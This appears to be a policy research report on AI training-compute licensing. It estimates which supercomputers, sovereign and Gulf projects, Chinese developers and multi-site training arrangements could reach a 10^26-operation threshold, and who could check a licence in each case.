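Of the four working machines, only El Capitan could pass the threshold within 90 days. It would need about 13 months to match Grok 4's training compute, and JUPITER would need about two years. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times.

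In practice the runs would probably take longer. These machines serve many research groups, and giving one to a single project for three months would stop everyone else's work. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) points out that most scientific supercomputers were not built for AI training, so reaching 34 percent utilisation could also be difficult. A government that considered a model urgent could still accept both drawbacks. The threshold is low enough for that to matter, even though the machine is tiny by a leading developer's standards.

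### The US Energy Department's new systems

Solstice is the only public system in the table that could compete with a leading developer's training cluster. In 90 days it could perform about 1.3 times as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4. The Department of Energy expects researchers to use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science" (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025).

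It is unclear when Solstice will be finished. The department gave no completion date when it announced the system in October 2025, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. NVIDIA (2025) expected the much smaller Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. At $50,000 per chip, Solstice's hardware would cost about $5 billion, while El Capitan cost at most $600 million.

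It also isn't clear who will run Solstice. The department describes a new model in which government and industry share the investment and the computing power. Oracle might run the machine for government scientists, or Argonne might run it and let Nvidia or Oracle use part of it. In either case, some users would rely on an outside operator. As part of the same partnership, Oracle agreed to give the department immediate access to its existing AI chips, which is closer to ordinary cloud rental.

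Lux, which is in operation, is a product of such a partnership. AMD paid part of the cost, and the Oak Ridge facility runs the system for the department. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight AI chips) go to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science, and the other half are for paying users, including AMD. A company that buys time on Lux therefore relies on a government laboratory as its outside operator.

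Few of these customers would need a licence. The smallest purchase, 175,000 node-hours over six months, is enough for about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4 percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Even all of the system's node-hours for a year would fall slightly short of the threshold.

Lux also took longer than planned. The Department of Energy (2025) promised to build it "at record speeds" and deploy it in early 2026. According to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026), it was in service by November, about 13 months after the announcement.

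The original plan for Lux also included Oracle, whose cloud infrastructure the system would use (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2025). A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A "state-run" machine can therefore have daily staff who work for a contractor and software that comes partly from a cloud company. The contractor could technically refuse a run, but it would be refusing its client, the government.

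Discovery should follow Lux at Oak Ridge in 2028, according to StorageReview. Los Alamos National Laboratory is to receive Mission and Vision, two machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Department of Energy, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*, 2026). In Texas, a university center opened Horizon, which the National Science Foundation funds, to its first users in November. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) calls it the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States.

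### Three kinds of "sovereign" compute

Governments are announcing their own AI projects at a growing rate, often under the name "sovereign AI". The think tank CNAS counted these projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* and found that 59 percent are for infrastructure such as data centers, supercomputers and programs that give researchers access to compute. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. People use "sovereign" for at least three arrangements, which differ in who could check a licence.

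With state-owned and state-run machines, such as Alps and El Capitan, a national licensing regime would have the government licensing its own work.

A government can also pay for compute that a company runs. Epoch AI classes the AI cluster of Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, as public-private. Sakura planned in 2025 to expand to about 10,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 15,000 H100e. If a Japanese university trained a model there, Sakura could ask for the licence. If Sakura trained its own model, nobody outside the company could ask for the licence unless the government's funding came with a right to inspect.

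Private data centers on national soil may have no state ownership or funding. The cloud company Nscale, for example, planned a site in Loughton, England, for up to 45,000 Blackwell chips, about 110,000 H100e. The British government would not control what runs there, but it could pass a law requiring Nscale to check licences. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that countries hosting AI compute can more easily impose their rules on it, because laws are hard to enforce on machines abroad. In October 2023 they surveyed six large cloud companies and found H100s on offer in only two countries, the United States and the Netherlands. Many more countries will have such chips by now.

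### Europe's gigafactories and the Gulf campuses

Most of the largest plans outside the US and China combine state support with private companies. The next table uses Epoch AI's dataset, which in 2025 listed all of these projects as planned. Epoch no longer maintains the dataset, and projects due in 2026 may have started work or been delayed since then.

| Project | Planned compute, H100e | Companies or agencies involved | Timetable as of 2025 |
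|---|---|---|---|
| Five EU AI gigafactories | At least 100,000 each | EU and private partners, not yet chosen | Second half of 2026, but still seeking proposals |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | About 250,000 | G42 and OpenAI | 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | About 2.5 million | G42 and OpenAI | Around 2029 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, first phase | 45,000 | Humain, with Nvidia chips | 2026 |
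| Humain, full plan | About 1.5 million | Humain, with Nvidia and AMD | 2030 |
| Saudi Data and AI Authority | Up to 13,000 | The authority, with Nvidia | No date |
| DataVolt, Saudi Arabia, first 300 megawatts | About 500,000 | DataVolt, a private company | 2028 |

The larger figures are little more than guesses based on a site's planned power capacity and the chips that might be on sale when it opens. The whole Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE is supposed to reach five gigawatts, which Epoch converts to about 20 million H100e, equal to all the AI compute that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. An announcement on this scale shows ambition but is very weak evidence of what will be running in 2030.

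The European plan would expand what a government could do alone by more than its size suggests. One gigafactory with 100,000 H100e could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 34 days, and two could match Grok 4's training compute in three months. But all five together would have only 29 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch classes the gigafactories as public-private, so companies may well run them. European governments would then have a supplier that could check licences, but they would also have some say over how that supplier used the machines.

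Stargate UAE is even less like a national supercomputer. G42, an Emirati technology company, is to build the wider campus and operate it with several US companies, and OpenAI is the expected user. If a US cloud company runs the machines, it could check OpenAI's licence, and both the American and Emirati governments could order it to. The Emirates would gain jurisdiction and influence, but their own researchers could not simply take over the cluster for a training run.

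Saudi Arabia's plans come closer to state computing capacity. Epoch lists the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, as the owner of its planned 13,000 H100e system, which would take almost nine months to reach the threshold. Humain's first phase could reach it in about 76 days, but Humain is a company, and it would operate the system and also be its user if it trains its own models.

### Secret and exempt systems

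Public data cannot show how much compute defence and intelligence agencies have. Supercomputers have long served military as well as academic users, and some of the largest military systems are publicly known. El Capitan belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency itself announced the Mission and Vision supercomputers. There is no good public evidence that any government has a secret cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Anything further about such clusters is conjecture, although one can estimate how hard they would be to hide.

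Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 75,000 GB200 chips, which would cost up to $3.8 billion and draw about 160 megawatts, excluding cooling. The purchase probably wouldn't be noticeable in sales figures, because the cluster would equal only 1 percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and 6 percent of the 3.4 million H100 equivalents whose owners are mostly unidentified. The building and its power supply would be harder to hide from satellites and the electricity company, but a government could disguise the site's purpose or put it on a military base.

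A cluster for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be much easier to hide. It would need about 15,000 GB200s, costing up to $750 million and drawing 31 megawatts, slightly less than the 35 megawatts El Capitan draws. A large intelligence agency could probably afford such a machine, and from outside it would look like an ordinary data center.

An agency might not need to hide its training if the licensing law exempted it. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A training licensing law might well include a similar exemption, since governments are reluctant to let regulators into classified programs. A military training run on El Capitan would then need no approval, even though the machine's location and chip count are public.

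### Taking over private compute

A government could also train a model on a company's machines. The simplest way is to rent them, in which case the cloud company could still check the licence. In an emergency, a government might instead order a company to provide computing capacity. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other orders, though it isn't clear how far this power would extend to running a cluster for months.

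Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 19 percent of the computing capacity at the Stargate site in Abilene as of November 2026. A government with authority over Oracle could get that much compute far sooner than it could build its own. Chinese authorities may have similar options with the chips that Chinese companies own.

In such a case, Oracle would still run the machines and could see that a large training run was under way, but a government order could forbid it to refuse the work or disclose it. Other countries that relied on Oracle to check licences would have no protection, because the government responsible for enforcing the licence in the US would be ordering the run.

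## Chinese developers: owned chips, domestic cloud and rented capacity abroad

An international training licence would have to cover Chinese developers too. By the fullest public count, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e around the start of 2026, roughly a third of it in data centers outside China. Few Chinese developers publish anything about their chips, so it is much harder to tell how much of this compute they run themselves than it is for US developers.

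### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the top US hyperscalers and a smaller share than in earlier years. Nvidia's official sales to China account for about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of this. Huawei's Ascend chips add about 700,000, according to Epoch data in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and AMD's chips about 20,000. The estimate covers companies based in China, whether or not the state owns them, but leaves out smuggled chips and any compute the companies rent abroad.

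Pilz and colleagues, whose dataset ran to early 2025, put China's share at 15 percent, or about 170,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk's figures show that Nvidia had legally sold China about 440,000 by April 2025, so the dataset missed most of China's chips. Given its low coverage overall, it must have missed an even larger fraction of everyone else's, which made China's share look too large. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on AI clusters as lower bounds, which is right for the amount of compute but not for the share. China's share has probably also fallen since the dataset ended, because US companies bought enormous numbers of chips during 2025, while Nvidia's official exports to China stopped in the spring.

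A newer estimate falls between the two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an analysis of customs records from October 2026, which finds that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The analysis counts chips by location, so it can include smuggled ones. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100e. Adding that to the 1.12 million H100e that Chinese companies acquired legally gives about 9 percent of the world total, so the 5 and 10 percent figures are compatible.

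Chinese officials publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that officials at an industry conference gave a figure of 788 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the total at 1,590 × 10<sup>18</sup> at the end of 2025. If that is also 16-bit, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the combined total of 1.8 million for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. But a doubling in six months is suspiciously fast, and the officials may have changed what they count.

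China's industry ministry wants the country to reach 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030, according to Hart (2026), *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. That would take growth of about 44 percent a year. The world's compute has been growing far faster, so China's share would fall even if it met the target. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

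### Chips outside the official sales figures

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or were sent to China by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about 90% of that total: servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro, and chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported but that seem to be missing from its data centers. Epoch lowers the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of all smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

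ChinaTalk's central estimate is lower, at 452,000. Both estimates draw on the same earlier study by CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e, at 690 H100e per megawatt for H100s and 1,210 for GB200s, though SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of 2026.

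Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Some of those servers may not have contained AI chips.

Smuggled chips may be rented out rather than used in-house. Small Chinese cloud companies have rented out servers with eight Nvidia A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*. Such a company could detect a large training run as well as Oracle could, but it would be reluctant to tell an international inspector how many chips it has if the US government might find out. ChinaTalk doubts that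 smuggled chips work well in very large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them.

### How the main developers get their compute

Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent run cloud services and train their own models, much as Google does. The table separates what the companies have disclosed from what journalists and analysts report.

| Developer | Compute in China | Compute abroad | Evidence |
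|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its own cloud, partly on chips it designs | Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | Press reports for the training abroad; the chip count is an estimate |
| ByteDance | Its own data centers and cloud | Oracle and other clouds, mainly in Malaysia | Press reports and analysts' estimates |
| Tencent | Its own cloud | 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud company | Reported contract |
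| DeepSeek | Its own cluster of 2,048 H800s in 2024; 160,000 Huawei chips planned | None known | The first is disclosed; the second is a press report |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Probably rented | Inferred from a US government review |

The large companies have money but not enough chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, about two-thirds of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Its chip division, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 AI chips, which ChinaTalk counts as only 70,500 H100 equivalents. Baidu, which also has both a cloud and its own models, has sold about 200,000 chips, or 25,800 H100 equivalents.

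DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese developer that trains in-house. It reported training its V3 model on its own 2,048 H800s, which have the H100's rated speed but slower connections. That cluster would need more than two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic. Hart describes the company's reported plan for a much larger site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100. If the newer chips in the plan each count as 0.5 to 0.8 of an H100, the site would have 80,000 to 130,000 H100e, two to three times what a 90-day run at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold needs.

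Huawei already has a data center of about that size in the same region, at Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, or very roughly 100,000 H100e. Huawei's chips may fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

Smaller laboratories mostly can't afford clusters like these. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model led a US agency to start mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. That suggests Moonshot used such chips but doesn't establish it. A laboratory that rents from Alibaba or Tencent at home would rely on a company that sells competing models for its licence check, as Anthropic does with Google.

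### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

US export rules long restricted the sale of chips to China but not their rental. Chinese customers could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but they could rent any number of them in Malaysia. Licences for the older H200 reportedly allowed each customer to buy up to 75,000 chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract in Japan covers about 38,000 H100e, close to what a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations requires.

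The total compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, adds up reported deals to get a minimum of about 670,000 H100e. For a maximum, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips owned by companies without a cloud business, chips in China and chips that US frontier developers use. That leaves about 9 million, a ceiling on what all customers combined could rent, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the minimum. ChinaTalk simulates the size of known projects, adds an allowance for undiscovered ones, and estimates 1.03 million H100e (range 0.6 to 1.8 million). It also asked the four largest US cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

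ChinaTalk also argues that communication delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs, but that seems wrong, because training needs fast connections between chips in the same data center, and the distance to the engineers hardly matters. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle, but Alibaba and ByteDance have evidently found ways to train abroad.

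Which government could order a licence check depends on the operator. ByteDance's largest foreign cluster, in Johor, Malaysia, is part of a project with Oracle. The United States can give orders to Oracle as a US company, and Malaysia can regulate the site. Japan can give orders to Tencent's supplier, while US influence there comes mainly through the supply of chips. China can give orders to ByteDance and Tencent but not easily to either operator. Capacity rented abroad is the part of Chinese compute best suited to an international regime, because the company that can stop a run answers to a different government from the developer.

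It may also be shrinking. In early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring overseas cloud partners to meet a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Chinese companies then hurried to reserve capacity before the rules tightened, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). On November 19, the US export control agency issued an interim rule that closes the loophole allowing China to rent Nvidia hardware, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

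Within days, Asian data centers responded by looking for American customers, and rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). CNBC reported that chip sellers told smaller clouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nanos and colleagues add that banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

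These reports are good evidence that operators will turn customers away to protect their own supply of chips. But the US rule works against a licensing regime in one respect, because a Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor will train at home if it can, on Huawei chips or smuggled ones, where no foreign operator could check its licence. The rule also doesn't necessarily end all access to foreign compute. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

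### State-owned operators

China's government also supplies compute. Tao describes a government-led expansion of regional computing centers, which the central government has endorsed. State-owned telecom companies run large clouds. No public source divides the national total among private companies, telecom companies and local governments.

Some state companies also rent computing capacity. TweakTown's *Loophole* cites The Information, which relied on anonymous sources, as reporting that China Telecom was seeking access to Nvidia chips through US clouds. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

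A developer that rents from China Telecom or a city's computing center does have an outside operator. Beijing could enforce a national licence more easily through such operators than through private firms. But other governments would gain much less assurance from this, because the same state would own the operator, issue the licence and perhaps want the model.

### A rough division of Chinese frontier compute

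ChinaTalk's count allows an estimate of the part abroad. In millions of H100e, with legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips in that order:

1.03 / (0.46 + 0.45 + 0.90 + 1.03) ≈ 36%

A second ChinaTalk article estimates how much compute China's AI companies need, instead of counting chips, and also arrives at a total of 2.8 million H100e. This gives some support for the denominator, but the estimate involves a lot of guesswork, by the article's own account, and can't confirm the split.

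The 36 percent foreign share covers compute for all uses. Chips abroad are mostly newer, so developers may use a larger fraction of them for frontier models. If that fraction is twice as high abroad as at home, the foreign share of frontier compute rises to 53 percent. Inside China, the large companies and DeepSeek run their own clusters, and the renters are mainly smaller laboratories. In the table, those laboratories account for an assumed 10 to 40 percent of the frontier compute at home.

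| Where developers get frontier compute | Rough share around the start of 2026 | Who could check a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, in China | 30–60% | Nobody outside the developer |
| Rented in China | 5–25% | A Chinese cloud, telecom company or public computing center |
| Abroad | 35–55% | Usually a foreign cloud company |

Errors in the chip counts could move the foreign share much further, to anywhere between 17 and 76 percent. ChinaTalk's total for compute abroad also includes clusters that Chinese companies built themselves, and any that they also operate have no outside operator. Domestic rental is probably the smallest of the three sources, but the evidence doesn't show which of the other two is larger.

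## Training one model across several data centers and operators

Google and Meta have trained leading models on chips in several buildings at once, and Microsoft has linked sites about 700 miles apart for the same purpose. In the best-documented cases, one company ran all the sites and could add up the compute used in the whole training run. If a developer uses several operators, each knows only its own part, and someone has to combine their records to check the licence.

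### Why one run may need several sites

The main reason to train one model across several data centers is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects that training clusters could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can generate. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta and Harvard, gives the same reason for spreading future runs over several regions.

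Epoch AI tested the idea by designing a 10-gigawatt cluster around 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, none with more than 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect the sites. The cluster could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days, and communication between sites would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough power for one, because a split run has more points of failure and is harder to engineer.

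### Exchanging updates at every step

The usual way to divide a run among sites is data-parallel training, in which each site holds at least one full copy of the model. At every step, each copy processes a different part of a batch of training data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers (one per parameter) for adjusting the model to reduce its errors. The sites exchange and average their gradients, then all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

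Every copy of the model has to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can stop them all. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet.

Developers also split each copy of the model across many chips because it is too large for one. Those chips need much faster connections to each other, so Meta keeps their traffic inside a building and sends only gradients and updated parameters between buildings. Traffic between buildings made up 11.3 percent of all traffic in its large training jobs.

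### Exchanging updates rarely

Another approach is to let each site train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication". All sites start a round with the same parameters, θ<sub>old</sub>. Each site then trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, often 100 or more, and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ<sub>m</sub>. With M sites, the average change is

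Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

The system treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. The update includes momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. All sites then start the next round from the new model. In the original experiments, training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

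Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times to avoid bursts of traffic, and it uses only 4 bits for each number it sends. Decoupled DiLoCo also stops sites from waiting for each other, because a central program merges the updates from whichever sites are ready.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, based on results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Newer experiments with eight groups of chips found no clear loss. The penalty is therefore probably small for a handful of sites, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

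### How much data the sites exchange

Suppose two sites train a model with 1 trillion parameters and send 16 bits per parameter. Each site sends the other 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes, per exchange. A standard optical channel carries 800 gigabits per second, so this takes 20 seconds. The table is based on 5-second training steps and chips that sit idle during each exchange. The last column gives the link speed needed if the sites could send data continuously while computing.

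| Method | Data sent each way | Sending time | Computing time between exchanges | Share of time spent computing | Link speed needed for continuous sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 20% | 3,200 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 20 seconds | 500 seconds | 96% | 32 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 99% | 8 gigabits per second |

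A company that can afford its own fibre doesn't need to limit how often its sites exchange updates. One pair of fibres can carry 64 such channels, which would cut the sending time to about 0.3 seconds. The chips would then compute 94 percent of the time even if the sites exchanged updates at every step. Meta has chosen this route. Li and colleagues write that they consider only methods that leave training results unchanged, because other methods would make it harder for Meta's researchers to find and fix problems.

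It isn't clear how few bits per number a large model needs. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A tiny test model needed 5 bits and could miss 2 percent of exchanges with little harm. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated a single bit, but only early in training, and large models may need more towards the end.

### Large runs at Google, Meta and Microsoft

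Google has split its main training runs across data centers for years. It trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips in several data centers, which exchanged updates at every step (*Gemini* (2023)). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same method for a later generation, on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers. Epoch AI guesses that the run used between 2 and 20 groups, or about 8,000 to 83,000 H100e, in a few buildings close together. That would fit SemiAnalysis's description of Google's sites, which has one main region in Ohio and another in Iowa and Nebraska. Three of the sites in the Iowa and Nebraska region are about 15 miles apart.

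Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, on 16,000 chips. Li and colleagues report that it used more than 100,000 chips across several buildings for Llama 4, and that it has run jobs of that size since. This is good evidence that Meta has used a cluster of 100,000 chips for a single run, which Epoch AI had been unable to establish. Meta now wants to link regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

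Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are much farther apart, at roughly 700 miles according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites" supporting one training job. TechInformed reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI researchers both use the network, so Microsoft is an outside operator for OpenAI's work but not for its own. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Microsoft's statements are weaker evidence than Google's and Meta's reports because they describe the network's purpose rather than a completed training run.

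Training across distant sites can be nearly as fast as training at one. In a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 percent of its single-site speed. Both sites belonged to Oracle's cloud, so one outside operator could have seen the whole run. Smaller companies are also linking distant sites. Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports on one such cluster at WhiteFiber, a North American AI infrastructure provider.

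### Results with infrequent exchange

The published experiments with DiLoCo and its successors are far smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over such links. In a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on standard tests, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

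The method also tolerates hardware failures better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the method, the cluster did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Large developers may therefore adopt such methods for reliability even if they have fast links.

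One of the largest models in these tests had 5 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 17,000 times fewer than xAI used for Grok 4. The experiments make a larger run plausible, but only ordinary training, in which machines exchange data frequently, has been publicly documented at frontier scale.

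### Models trained over the internet

Some groups train models on computers that many people and companies contribute over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters by ordinary methods would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would reduce this to about ten years, and also sending each value in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce it further to about 15 months.

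At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. INTELLECT-1, for example, had 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, followed in March 2026 and was trained over a network that anyone could join (*Covenant-72B* (2026)). If it was trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 was, it used about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, still roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Other work aims to make training possible on cheaper hardware. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 16 separate chips.

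Compute for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. The largest network it found in late 2025 would have needed three and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For now, such networks add almost nothing to the coverage gap. If one grew large enough to need a licence, no single operator could check it.

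### What each operator can see

The table separates three ways of using several sites, with examples of where developers have chips or have agreed to rent them. Microsoft's network is meant to run single jobs across sites. For the other examples, there is no public evidence that developers have combined the chips in one run.

| Arrangement | Example | What an outside operator can see | Who knows the total? |
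|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites of one operator | Microsoft's linked sites, used by OpenAI | Chips, hours and traffic at every site | The operator and the developer |
| Several operators serving one developer | Anthropic's chips at Amazon, Google and SpaceX | Its own sites, and the amount of data entering and leaving them | The developer |
| In-house and rented sites together | Google's own clusters and the chips it rents from SpaceX | The rented part only | The developer |

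Adding sites barely changes the licence check if one operator runs them all. Heim and colleagues call detection in this case relatively straightforward, because the company has the records for all its data centers. There is still no check if the operator is also the developer, as with Google's and Meta's own training runs.

A large training run split across several operators may look small to each of them. Each operator measures how much data its customer sends to outside machines and when, which can suggest that other sites are taking part. But it can't see how many chips those sites have or how long they have been running.

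Splitting one main training run across several operators would be difficult, partly because they often have different chips. Google's researchers have mixed two generations of TPUs in one run, and the slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest. Combining TPUs with Amazon's or Nvidia's chips would be even harder.

It is easier to do different stages of training in different places, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of workloads rather than a single job. INTELLECT-2 was trained by reinforcement learning over the internet, and the machines generating rollouts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track frontier training across several data centers, but the shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

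### Reporting the rate of computation

Heim and colleagues propose that operators estimate both how fast a customer can compute and how many operations it has performed in total. A customer might use one operator for only part of a run to keep its total there below the threshold, but the operator would still know from the customer's rate that it had enough chips for a run that needs a licence.

The law would have to convert its threshold into a rate by assuming a length for the run. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, the rate is

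10<sup>26</sup> / (7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

The 38,000 H100s in the earlier 90-day example compute at this rate. If the law assumed a 180-day run, it would also cover customers with 19,000 chips. Either rule would produce a manageable number of reports, because all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply at most about 530 customers of the larger size or 1,050 of the smaller, and much of that compute wasn't for rent.

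An operator can calculate the maximum computing rate from the customer's order, before any job starts. Once the chips are running, it can get a better estimate from their power use or from built-in counters that record how many instructions they have carried out. Serving a model to users can take as many chips as training one, so an operator that sees a high rate would still have to ask the customer what the chips are for.

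### Pooling records

Someone still has to add up the rate reports from separate companies. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure system for compute providers to share information about large customers without revealing more than necessary. Few companies can supply enough compute for a frontier run, so the system would need few members. Members would also have to establish who ultimately controls each account, because the records are useful only if an authority can tell which ones belong to the same developer.

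Sharing these figures could harm competition among the providers, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge the commercial and antitrust concerns. It would probably be better for each company to report to a regulator, which could combine the figures without showing them to the other companies.

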